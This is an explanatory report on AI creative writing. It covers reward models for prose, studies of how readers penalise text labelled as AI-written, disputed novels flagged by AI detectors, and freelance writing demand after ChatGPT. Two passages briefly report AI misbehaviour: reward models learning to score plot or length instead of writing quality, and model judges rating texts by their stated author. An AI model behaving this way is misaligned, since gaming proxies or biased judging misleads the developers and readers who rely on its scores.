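Developers who want better prose need a reward that tracks quality. One source is professional editing. An editor revises a paragraph of AI prose, and the developer keeps both versions. They have nearly the same content, so most of the difference lies in the writing. A reward model then learns a score *r* for each version, usually with this formula for the probability that a reader prefers the revised one:

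P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(original) − r(revised)))

Training adjusts the scores to bring P close to 1 across the collection. If the revised version scores 2 points higher, P is 88%.

The same formula works when experts choose between two separate texts, but those texts may also differ in plot or length, and the reward model may learn to score those differences instead of the prose. Training on edits has a different weakness, because an editor can cut a cliché but will seldom replace a dull idea. The model may therefore learn to write the same dull story more cleanly.

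The developer can use the reward model in further training or to choose among drafts. The gain depends on how accurately the model judges writing. Going by the WritingPreferenceBench results, the average reward model would be barely better than chance at picking which of two drafts experts prefer, while the best one would usually pick correctly.

A reward can also come from published novels. The model reads part of a novel and drafts a plan for the next chapter, and the plan earns a reward if it makes the real chapter easier to predict. This method needs no judge, but it penalises good ideas that the novelist did not have.

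To keep the model from settling on one kind of story, developers can add a bonus for variety:

reward = quality + λ × distance

Distance measures how much an answer differs from other answers to the same request, and λ sets the size of the bonus for it. Suppose a conventional story has a quality of 7 and a distance of 1, and a strange one has a quality of 5 and a distance of 4. With λ at 0.5, the conventional story scores higher, 7.5 to 7. With λ at 1, the strange one scores higher, 9 to 8, despite its lower quality. Midjourney, which is best known for generating images, has also researched how to train models to write more creatively, according to VentureBeat.

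### Asking for several answers, and revising them

People who use a commercial chatbot cannot change the rewards it was trained on, but they can word their requests differently. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety in poems by asking for five answers with a probability for each. This works because the chatbot then tends to give a typical *list*, which has some variety in it. The user can develop one of the less probable entries. The probabilities are only the model's estimates, and a low one does not make an idea good, so somebody still has to choose which entry to use.

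Revision is harder to get right. Hoel complained that a model's first draft is often better than its last. This may be because, as Gwern argues in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, models tend to treat corrections superficially and their own suggestions push a text towards chatbot prose.

Gwern's remedy is what he calls anti-examples. The user asks a model to improve a good piece of human writing, which usually makes it worse. The user then shows the model its own version as the draft and the original as the correction. Before suggesting anything new, the model has to work out why its earlier suggestions were bad. Gwern found that this helped with a very short story by the novelist Robin Sloan. He also has models generate many ideas, rank them and develop the best, and by 2025 he was getting results worth keeping. He gives no measurements of how much either technique helps.

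### Why AI companies spend little on prose

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that a model could become a great writer, but almost everything in current post-training works against it. Style competes with many other goals and is harder to measure than most of them. Companies aim for the average user, whose taste leaves little room for quirks. The people who produce training data often earn a fixed sum per item, so a rich answer that takes longer to read costs them money.

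Lambert also sees no market for such a model, since no company will give up mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote a little better than OpenAI's other models but was slow and expensive, and was soon withdrawn. The reviewer for Every also suspects that the large companies find coding more lucrative. Many customers would not want literary prose. Someone looking up a fact wants to read quickly, and Lambert expects that people will never read most of what AI agents write.

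This explains the prose of general assistants better than it explains the lack of a separate writing model. Lambert thinks a company could afford to build one, though it would have to redo all of post-training. The book model's developers got their computing power through a Google research programme, and Kannike needed only a laptop. Moonshot, the larger Chinese company that developed Kimi K2, also seems to have made some effort. Lambert credits it with careful work on that model's writing, and its successor, K2.6, did well on the first-chapter tests.

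Model size may be a more serious obstacle. Gwern suspects that high-end creative work needs large models. If so, the companies best able to build a great writing model would have the least reason to do so. However, a publisher or start-up with enough hardware can take a large downloadable model and train it further.

Lambert did not expect even a well-funded project to come close to the best human writers within a few years. He was writing when GPT-5 was current, before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. If base models built mainly for coding also get better at predicting fiction, the same specialised training could produce better novels without any large company deciding to spend more on prose.

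## How readers respond when told a text is AI-written

Even if models learn to write as well as novelists, some readers may still want books by people. That preference could keep human writers in work, but only if it affects what readers buy and if readers can find out who wrote a book. In experiments, people consistently rate a text slightly lower when they believe AI wrote it. There is much less evidence that they will pay less for it, and several publishers have struggled to establish how much AI was used in books they had already bought.

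### The disclosure penalty

The disclosure penalty is the drop in a text's rating when readers learn that AI wrote it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes sixteen experiments on this penalty, which the management researchers Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,491 participants. Participants read short poems or stories, most of them by ChatGPT. Some were told that AI had written the text, while others read the same text and believed that a person had, so any difference in ratings comes from the label.

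Labeling a text as AI-written lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A story rated 5.0 on a seven-point scale would drop to about 4.7. The drop was not statistically significant on some measures in some experiments, but the researchers tried hard to eliminate it and found no reliable way to do so.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
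|---|---|
| First or third person, poetry or prose, emotional tone | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Judging the text as art or for its objective quality | No change |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, but not in later ones |
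| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI's help | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

In one experiment, readers marked down prize-winning stories by human authors almost equally whether they believed that AI had written them alone or had helped a person write them. A novelist who admits to some help from AI may therefore lose about as much goodwill as one who admits that AI wrote the whole book.

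Readers who believed AI was involved also found the text less authentic, and this accounted statistically for the lower ratings, though it may not have caused them. Participants gave both judgments in the same sitting, so someone who disliked a story because of its label may also have marked it down for authenticity.

In most of these experiments, the human label identified the author only as a participant in an earlier study. The 6.2% therefore reflects how much readers prefer an unknown amateur to a machine. Their preference would presumably be stronger if the label named a favourite novelist.

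Language models have a similar bias. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of models which of two texts better captured a given style (Princeton CDH, 2025). They sometimes swapped the authorship labels, and both people and models judged the same text differently depending on its supposed author. A benchmark that uses a model as its judge should therefore hide who wrote each text.

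### When readers like the AI text better

Raj and colleagues kept the text the same, so they could not compare AI stories with human ones. Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University varied both the author and the label in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Some of the labels were false. ChatGPT based its stories on the human ones, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, so it did not have to find its own subjects.

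Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that AI stories scored 6% higher than human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and a further 3% higher when readers believed a person had written them. AI stories falsely labelled as human-written therefore scored highest. If a human label helps both kinds of story equally, AI stories would still score at least as well as human ones for quality when both are labelled honestly.

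That result is discouraging for human writers, but it depends on only six stories, so one weak human story could account for much of the gap. The participants were also general readers. In the blind comparison with trained writers, general readers had already preferred AI prose, while expert readers had rejected AI prose produced by prompting.

In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Guessing at random would produce a result close to 52%, but almost never one as low as 39% if about half of the participants took part in each experiment. Readers apparently noticed a difference between the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg suggests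 that people underestimate what AI can do because they assume that creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who assumes this will attribute the more moving story to the human writer.

People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not, as Holloway points out in *News Summary*, an article for self-publishing authors. Both groups rated their own expertise, however, and some who said they knew literature may have been enthusiastic novel readers with no training in it.

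Disclosure can also remove an advantage that AI-written text has when it is unlabeled. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, participants read stories that ChatGPT had generated from their own personal stories, as well as existing stories by other people. Without labels, they felt more empathy for the ChatGPT stories, which scored 4.30 on average, compared with 3.96 for the human stories. When they knew who had written each one, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer significant. The human writers were at a disadvantage because they had not written for that particular reader, but novelists face the same disadvantage.

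### Ratings and willingness to pay

Readers give up nothing by rating a story low, so they may do it to express disapproval of AI even if they still want to know how the story ends. A reader may also admire an AI novel but refuse to buy it out of loyalty to human writers. To find out how strongly readers prefer human writing, researchers have to make them give something up.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) varied who readers thought had written a short story. They had GPT-4 write the story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown and then the story. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. The text stopped just as the professor began to answer a student's email.

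Participants then stated the most they would pay from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. A computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price and read on, and everyone else kept the money. Participants therefore had reason to answer honestly, since overstating their interest could mean paying more than the ending was worth to them, and understating it could mean missing the ending at a price they would have accepted. They also stated how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text in return for the ending.

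As in other experiments, the AI label lowered ratings, here by 0.28 standard deviations. But the average offer of money differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and the offer of work by less than 2%. People in the AI group spent about 2% less time reading. None of these differences was statistically significant. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Even these people offered about as much for the AI story as for the supposedly human one.

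The experiment rules out a large effect on payment but not a small one. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so the drop in ratings of 0.28 standard deviations should reduce offers by about 1.3 cents, or 7 to 8%. Abel and Johnson could rule out only payment differences above 0.18 standard deviations. That is 2.7 cents if the standard deviation of the offers was 15 cents, which is plausible for answers between 0 and 50. They could therefore have missed a drop in payment in line with the drop in ratings.

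Abel and Johnson's readers were also halfway through a story when they made their offers, and each had seen only one label. A customer in a bookshop has read nothing yet and can choose a human author's book from the same shelf. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not apply to the decision to start reading.

In one experiment, Raj and colleagues also let participants give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. The plain AI label did not significantly lower ratings in that experiment either, so this is weak evidence on whether labels affect ratings and payments differently.

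Research on visual art suggests the opposite. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which people bidding real money offered less for artworks they believed AI had helped make. Even slight AI involvement lowered bids considerably. A picture is often a unique object that the buyer keeps and shows to others, while most readers want a story for the experience of reading it. Literary hardbacks may be more like pictures in this respect than romance e-books are.

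Book sales are harder to interpret. Holloway mentions a study in which self-published books with signs of AI sold less, but a preference for human authors cannot explain the gap where buyers see no AI label.

McGurk and Khachaturov predict that as machine-made work becomes abundant, buyers will pay extra for work they know a person made, as some already do for handmade goods. The strongest version of their claim is that demand for human work will rise with its price, but they concede that nobody has yet systematically documented such demand. They also raise the objection that factory goods drove down hand workers' earnings and displaced much of their trade. They think AI differs from factories because it also competes in markets where buyers care who made a thing, but they warn that a high premium might support only a few people.

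The average preference for human writing in these experiments is too small to protect many writers from cheaper competition. If readers would pay $10 for a human novel and 6% less for an equally good AI one, they would choose the AI novel over a $10 human one whenever it cost less than $9.40. Somebody who can produce the AI novel for a few hundred dollars can charge much less than that. Human novelists would depend on the readers whose preference for human writing is far stronger than average.

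### *Shy Girl* and other disputed books

Readers can act on a preference for human authors only if texts carry accurate labels. In March 2026, Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, cancelled the US edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling the book in Britain. Ballard had self-published the novel before Hachette bought it and released it in Britain in November 2025, according to The Blog Herald's *Hachette pulled a horror novel from release* (2026).

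People on social media claimed that Ballard's book was largely AI-generated, and the detection company Pangram said AI had produced about 78% of the text. Ballard denied using AI. She said an editor had made AI-assisted changes to the self-published version and that she was taking legal action (凤凰网, *AI写作指控席卷出版业*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a WIRED report).

A score of 78% across a whole novel is strong evidence that a language model had a large part in the wording. It is much weaker evidence about who used the model, or whether a human draft came first. The test on research abstracts found that Pangram often flags a human text after only a light AI edit. The score is therefore compatible with Ballard's account but does not confirm it.

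Hachette had a public controversy and a finished book to consider, but later disputes arose before publication. In November 2026, the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher ran it through Pangram and the result suggested AI use. A two-book deal in Germany and offers from Holland and Italy are reportedly now falling through, according to *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) from Entangled Text, a news page run by a company that sells AI writing software. O'Connor Mertens says she wrote the book herself and has eleven drafts, along with handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

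Publishers that screen enough books are bound to falsely accuse some authors. At the error rates that Graphite measured on web articles, a detector would wrongly flag 14 to 18 of every 1,000 human manuscripts. The rate for novels should be lower because they contain far more text to analyze, but an author can lose several contracts over a single mistake. Some writers are already worried. The novelist Andrea Bartz told WIRED that she had expected a witch hunt almost as soon as the *Shy Girl* story broke.

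A publisher may also act without knowing exactly how AI was used. Les Éditions du Boréal, in Montreal, ended its relationship with the prize-winning novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal said it could not establish exactly how AI had been used and that there might never be a definite answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of AI.

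Authors who don't disclose their use of AI can prosper. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) describes Coral Hart, who told the *Guardian* that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, and who advises other authors not to disclose it. Given the experiments on labels, this is sound commercial advice as long as nobody discovers the AI use.

### Can a writer prove that a book is human?

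The simplest certificate is a signed promise. An honest author loses nothing by signing, but neither does a dishonest one unless somebody can expose the lie, which becomes less likely as AI text gets harder to detect.

Several companies therefore sell software that records how an author writes. The WIRED report names Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Such programs may log keystrokes, keep every version of a document, or create a time-stamped cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one comma produces a different code, so an author who registered the code in May can later use it to show that this exact text existed then, but not who wrote it.

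A different weakness of keystroke records is that they can be faked. Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, points out that a person can retype an AI text word for word or have a program simulate the typing. Spero sells a competing way of checking authorship, but he is right. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 100,000-word novel takes about 42 hours, and retyping 370 of them would take more than 15,000. The work would be a serious obstacle for someone who publishes that many novels but would hardly deter someone hoping for one large advance, and either of them could avoid it by using typing software.

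Drafts and notes are better evidence because they show how a book changed. A faker would have to produce abandoned scenes, corrections and a believable order of events. But a model that can write a novel can also write rougher versions of it, so drafts will probably become weaker evidence as models improve. Honest authors often have messy records because they move between documents, write by hand or dictate ideas into a phone, and no single program captures all of this. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, opposes making writers prove that they did not use AI.

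Certificates also need a rule about how much AI use to allow. McGurk and Khachaturov propose asking whether a particular person's judgment or authorship is part of what the customer is paying for. Under that test, a novelist who used a model to check spelling would still qualify. Readers seem to be stricter, since they penalised AI help as heavily as full AI authorship, so they might not pay the full premium for work whose label permitted some help.

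Schemes that rely on people who know the author and have something to lose are the most likely to last. An editor who has discussed a plot with a novelist for two years has evidence that a file can't provide, and a contract can require the author to repay the advance if a promise about AI turns out to be false. This favours established writers. A newcomer who sends a finished manuscript to strangers has nobody who saw the work develop, and self-published authors may have no editor at all.

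### Whether the penalty will fade

Readers may get used to AI fiction, as people did with photography and recorded music, which also met resistance at first. Sears and Weisberg's results give this some support, because participants who felt more positive about AI rated AI-labelled stories higher than sceptics did. The penalty could shrink if attitudes toward AI generally improve.

Familiarity with AI alone has not reduced the penalty so far. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between people who knew AI tools well and people who did not, and the penalty persisted from March 2023 to June 2024. Abel and Johnson also found that familiarity made no significant difference. Reading about AI's impressive abilities did not reduce the penalty either, so it does not seem to depend mainly on underestimating the technology, contrary to what Weisberg's explanation might suggest. Readers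 who prefer human writers out of concern for writers' livelihoods have no reason to change their minds as the models improve.

Comparisons over a longer period are rough. In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues surveyed 260 US adults and found that they enjoyed stories more when they thought a person had written them, according to the Institute for Public Relations. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a later experiment in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones, and an AI label lowered a story's ratings whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. In the later Villanova experiment, readers rated the AI stories higher, but a human label still raised ratings by 3%. That gain looks smaller than the Michigan penalty of 6.2%, but the two teams used different stories and measures, so the difference is not evidence that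 the effect of labels has declined.

The penalty could also grow. When publishers cancel a book over undisclosed AI use, they show readers that they regard it as a form of cheating, and McGurk and Khachaturov expect human work to gain status as it becomes scarcer. Raj, Berg and Seamans leave open whether the penalty will persist, fade or reverse. If it fades, authors will have less reason to hide their use of AI, so honest labels will become more common but will no longer help human writers.

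## Freelance writing marketplaces after ChatGPT

Clients use online marketplaces such as Upwork and Freelancer to hire people for single jobs, including much of the routine commercial writing that language models do well. The researchers who have studied these sites most closely agree that demand for such writing fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their estimates range from 2% fewer contracts to more than 50% fewer job posts for some kinds of copy, partly because the researchers counted different things.

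### Why marketplaces show effects early

A client who needs a product page posts a job on a marketplace with a budget and a deadline. Freelancers bid, the client chooses one, and the contract ends when the freelancer delivers the text. If the client writes the next page with a chatbot, the marketplace gets one fewer job post.

Salaried employment changes more slowly than freelance work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that a salaried job combines many tasks, such as answering email and attending meetings, and AI may take over only some of them. The employer still needs someone to do the rest. Freelancers often finish several projects a month, and the marketplace records every contract and payment, so researchers can see a change within months.

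### How far demand for writing fell

The most widely cited estimates come from three studies. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes one by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, and the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* describes another by Ole Teutloff and colleagues. The Brookings article presents the third, by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou.

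| Study | Data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | 1.4 million job posts, July 2021 to July 2023 | Posts for manual work, such as audio and video editing | 30.37% fewer writing posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | More than 3 million job posts, before and after ChatGPT's release | Posts for work that AI assists or does not affect | About 24% fewer posts for work that ChatGPT can largely take over |
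| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | Contracts and earnings on Upwork, up to six to eight months after the release | Freelancers in fields such as data entry and video editing | 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings |

Job posts for writing fell more than those in any other field that Demirci and colleagues examined. Posts for software and web development fell by 20.62%, and those for engineering fell by 10.42%. The declines were greatest in fields where people often searched for AI tools, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT caused the declines.

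Teutloff and colleagues sorted the job posts into 116 skill groups to see which kinds of writing lost demand. Posts for "about us" pages and property descriptions fell by more than 50%. Both need only facts the client already has, and the client can quickly tell whether the result is good enough. Posts for proofreading and for translation between western European languages also fell, but posts for creative writing, which the researchers grouped with explainer videos, increased.

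Both studies end about eight months after ChatGPT's release, but one found 30% fewer posts and the other 2% fewer contracts. Some posts never lead to a hire, and those may have been the first to disappear. Clients on Upwork can also search profiles and invite a freelancer directly, as Siddiq and Zhang (2026) explain in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, so contracts can fall less than public posts. The 30% is therefore probably a poor guide to how much paid work writers lost in those months. Hui and colleagues' comparison group included freelancers in data entry and administrative work, where they expected ChatGPT to have little effect. If those freelancers also lost some jobs to it, the 2% understates writers' losses.

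### A difference-in-differences calculation

All three studies measure losses against a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented, but they give a result close to that of Demirci and colleagues.

| Posts per month | October 2022 | June 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10,000 | 6,300 | −37% |
| Manual work | 8,000 | 7,200 | −10% |

If writing had followed manual work, it would also have fallen by 10%, to 9,000 posts. The actual figure of 6,300 is 30% below that. Researchers usually do the same calculation with logarithms:

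ln(6,300 / 10,000) − ln(7,200 / 8,000) = −0.462 − (−0.105) = −0.357

The effect is again a 30% fall, since e^−0.357 is 0.70. In this example, writing posts fell by 37%, so a headline saying they fell by 30% is wrong. The Decoder had to update its article to clarify that the published figure was relative to manual work.

A mismatch between the groups can make the effect look too large. If writing posts were already shrinking by 1% a month relative to manual ones before ChatGPT, that trend alone would have reduced the expected 9,000 posts to about 8,300 over eight months. The effect of ChatGPT would then be a 24% fall.

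ChatGPT can also affect the comparison group. A client who saves money on blog posts may spend it on a video. If this raised manual posts in June from 7,200 to 7,500, the calculated fall in writing posts would be 33%, although clients posted as many writing jobs as before.

### Fewer jobs with larger budgets

Hui and colleagues found that freelancers' earnings fell further than their number of contracts, so earnings per contract fell by about 3%. Yet Demirci and colleagues found that client budgets for jobs prone to automation rose by 5.71%. Those jobs also required 2.18% more skills, which suggests that the simplest ones had disappeared.

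Losing the cheapest jobs can raise the average budget even while pay falls. Suppose clients post 50 jobs at $50 and 50 at $200, for an average of $125. If 30 of the $50 jobs disappear and every other job pays 5% less, the average rises to about $149, even though total spending falls by 16%.

The remaining automatable jobs also attracted 8.57% more applications each, which lowers the chance that any one application succeeds by about 8%.

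Manav Raj, Robert Seamans and Shun Yiu studied how freelancers responded to ChatGPT, using about 6.6 million monthly records of 312,143 freelancers on a large marketplace. According to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, total contracts and earnings on the site held steady, but established freelancers submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids. Copywriters and translators were especially likely to move into entirely different kinds of work. In fields where demand had held up better, skilled freelancers bid for a larger share of cheap jobs because they faced more competition.

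A steady total can hide copywriters' losses, because growth in other fields can offset them. It does suggest that some copywriters found other work on the same site. Some may have fully replaced their lost writing income this way, but these totals don't show how many.

### Beginners and highly rated freelancers

Experienced writers fared no better than others and may have fared worse. Brookings reports that freelancers with better client feedback and longer records lost *more* contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. This difference is less certain than the average loss. The review *AI and jobs* notes that the losses of high-quality workers were not always statistically significant, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on how AI affects freelancers' skills, calls the evidence that they suffered most "suggestive".

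Job posts seem to show a different pattern. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest falls in jobs lasting one to three weeks and in jobs for beginners. Both findings can be true. A client who used to pay a beginner for a simple text can get it from ChatGPT, while one who used to pay extra for a reliable expert may now hire somebody cheaper who uses ChatGPT. Highly rated writers may also have lost small jobs that they used to take between large projects.

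Experience seems to help more where AI assists workers than where it replaces them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises the Teutloff study's finding that, in fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled workers and fell for novices. Novice writers face the same difficulty getting started, but have less reason to expect their prospects to improve after a few years of practice.

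### Commoditization

Commoditization means buyers come to see different suppliers' work as interchangeable and choose more by price, as they do with wheat or copper. If ChatGPT improves weak writers' copy more than strong writers' copy, clients have less reason to pay for strong writers. Siddiq and Zhang tested for commoditization across all fields on Upwork, using 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

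The study covered 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022 and gave each an AI-exposure score, which is the share of tasks in the freelancer's field that a language model could make at least twice as fast without loss of quality. The score is 0.02 for photography, 0.20 for accounting and 0.80 for legal translation. Translation had the highest score in the sample, and "most exposed" in the main results means a field at that level. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields fell by about 7% relative to fields with no exposure.

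The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win in a quarter. They divided the information that clients see into four parts:

predicted contracts = average + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

The model uses the logarithm of contracts plus one. Self-presentation covers the profile's title, description and listed skills. Credentials cover education, past employment and a portfolio, and reputation covers ratings, badges and client comments. To find how much each part contributes, the researchers fitted the model with all 16 combinations of the four parts and averaged how much the prediction changed when they added each one.

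In the most exposed fields, the combined contribution of the three kinds of skill information fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Most of the fall in skill's contribution follows from arithmetic, so it isn't direct evidence that clients now care less about skill. The four contributions must add up to predicted demand, and demand had fallen by about 7%. A profile also reveals a freelancer's trade, so if clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" in a profile predicts fewer contracts, even if clients choose *among* translators exactly as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline is mechanical, and put more weight on how it was distributed and on the rise in price's contribution.

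Their next tests are more convincing because they compare strong and weak freelancers. They split the sample in half by how much work each profile's skill information had predicted before ChatGPT, then tested whether the gap between the halves narrowed more in exposed fields. It narrowed by an additional 6.2% over the whole period and by 10.3% in the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026. If freelancers with strong profiles used to win twice as many contracts as those with weak ones, and still do in an unexposed field, a further narrowing of 10.3% would reduce that ratio to about 1.8 in the most exposed field, so a strong profile would still help a good deal, but less than before.

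A similar test divided freelancers by hourly rate. Over the whole period, the shift towards cheaper freelancers was 3.2% and not statistically significant. In the last four quarters it was 7.9% and clearly significant. Price could also have come to matter more because clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, but then work would have shifted towards expensive freelancers.

The study uses the rates on writers' profiles in March 2026. A writer who cut their rate from $60 to $35 in 2024 to keep clients therefore counts as cheap throughout the study, so part of the apparent shift could come from experts lowering their prices. Siddiq and Zhang found that posted rates were fairly stable, which limits this problem. They also could not follow individual clients, so they could not tell whether existing clients changed what they look for or the clients who cared most about skill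 left. Either would hurt experts.

The evidence on experience and price is thus reasonably consistent. Hui and colleagues found early signs that a good reputation had become less valuable for freelance writers, and Siddiq and Zhang found the same across fields exposed to AI more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The move towards cheaper freelancers is newer, and it may be stronger or weaker among writers because Siddiq and Zhang's study covers all fields together.

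### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Demand for writing on Upwork apparently kept falling. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* cites an independent analysis of 2.2 million posts in which writing fell by 32% in 2025, more than any other category. Translation fell by 20% and web and mobile development by 13%. These year-on-year changes have no comparison group, and many other categories shrank too, so AI may not explain the whole fall in writing. Still, relative to a category that fell by 14%, writing fell by about 21%.

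Clients seem to be using ChatGPT for some of the writing they used to hire freelancers to do. Content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. Learning to use AI may not protect writers, because jobs that ask for AI-generated written content have also lost share on Upwork.

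A study by the Higher School of Economics in Moscow found that Russian freelancers who work with text had also become less active, with no comparable decline in marketing or programming, as Ионина (2026) reported in *Злоба пера*, an article for the newspaper Izvestia. This contrast makes a general slump in freelancing an unlikely explanation. However, lower activity is harder to interpret than fewer contracts, because discouraged writers may bid less often even when jobs are available.

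*Freelancers' Professional Activities under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence* (Strebkov, 2026) compares surveys from 2024 and 2025 on the Russian marketplace Freelance.ru. The share of freelancers who used AI for professional tasks had grown significantly, and freelancers' opinion of it had improved. If AI lets each freelancer finish more work in a week, each can compete for more jobs, which puts downward pressure on prices even where clients post as many jobs as before.

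*Using the Tool That Replaces You* is based on interviews conducted between May and August 2025 with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, nine of them in marketing and writing. Twenty-one used AI in their work, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. Most of the sixteen thought it mainly threatened other people, such as beginners or those who did not update their skills.

One freelancer in search-engine and social-media marketing said that clients offer less than her price and, when she asks why, tell her "I can do this with AI, too." This bargaining tactic can work even if the client is wrong or never tries AI. Another freelancer had left graphic design for academic writing because AI could now do the basic tasks that used to pay well. In his circle, logos once had an informal minimum price of five dollars but now sold for one to three. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design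 templates and AI.

The study calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients use it too, the work looks easier and the price falls. The interviews show how this could happen, but give little evidence of how often it does. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, two of them in marketing and writing. None said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, and established copywriters may be better able to refuse a low offer.

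### Reports of a rebound

Some marketplaces have reported that demand for human freelancers is recovering. Freelancer's jobs index for the second quarter of 2025 covers more than 251,000 projects on its site. "Communications" jobs grew 25.2%, faster than any other category, according to TechRadar's *'Clients are increasingly looking for unique, human creativity'*. TechRadar links the rise to "AI slop fatigue", meaning customers are tired of bland machine-made content.

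The increase may well be real, but it doesn't show that copywriters have recovered what they lost. The category includes drafting contracts and editing manuscripts, which are very different from writing product descriptions. The index counts the projects clients posted, not how many led to a hire or what they paid. A large percentage increase can also leave posts below their earlier level. If posts drop from 100 to 70 and then grow by 25.2%, they reach only about 88.

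Demand for people to correct AI's work rose by 70% in a year, according to Upwork figures cited in *Компании всё чаще нанимают дизайнеров и копирайтеров исправлять работу ИИ*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. These jobs suggest that some clients tried AI and were unhappy with the result. But repairing a text usually pays less than writing one. For example, if such jobs grew from 100 to 170 a month at $60 each, the extra $4,200 would replace the income from only 21 articles at $200 each.

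Other new AI-related work has gone mostly to programmers. Out of 1.4 million posts, Demirci and colleagues found 903 that asked for ChatGPT skills, and 82% of those were in software and web development. That leaves about 160 for all other fields combined.

Freelancer and Upwork earn money when clients hire through their sites, so they benefit from persuading clients that people are worth paying and freelancers that there is still work. Their counts may still be correct. Teutloff and colleagues, who had no such interest, also found growth in creative writing. But Upwork's writing posts fell 32% in 2025, which is harder to reconcile with a general recovery. The most likely explanation for the conflicting reports is that demand has grown for some work that needs judgment or a distinctive voice, while demand for routine copy continues to fall.

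### Work that marketplaces do not record

When a job post disappears, the marketplace has no record of who does the work instead. Marketing and social-media staff in Russian companies increasingly use AI for tasks that copywriters and editors used to do, according to *Один копирайтер с ИИ вместо целого штата* (Устаров, 2026), a television channel's summary of the Izvestia report. An employee who spends an extra hour a week on these tasks may replace several small commissions without a change in job title. The client may also have sent the work to an agency or decided that the text wasn't needed.

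Writers who leave the site can also disappear from the data. Siddiq and Zhang could include only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. Suppose that 20 of 100 equally busy writers close their accounts, and the other 80 win 7% fewer contracts. The group has lost about 26% of its work on the site, but the remaining profiles show a loss of only 7%. Some of those who left may have found better jobs, so the larger figure would not measure hardship either. The sample also excludes everyone who joined after 2022, so it can't show whether starting a career has become harder.

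Marketplace data can also overstate a writer's losses. Someone who meets a client on Upwork and later works for that client directly will appear to have lost a contract, although their income may have risen. An established copywriter with ten regular clients may hardly use these sites. To find out how such writers are doing, researchers would need tax records or repeated surveys of the same people, including those who no longer write for a living.

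## AI-written articles on the open web

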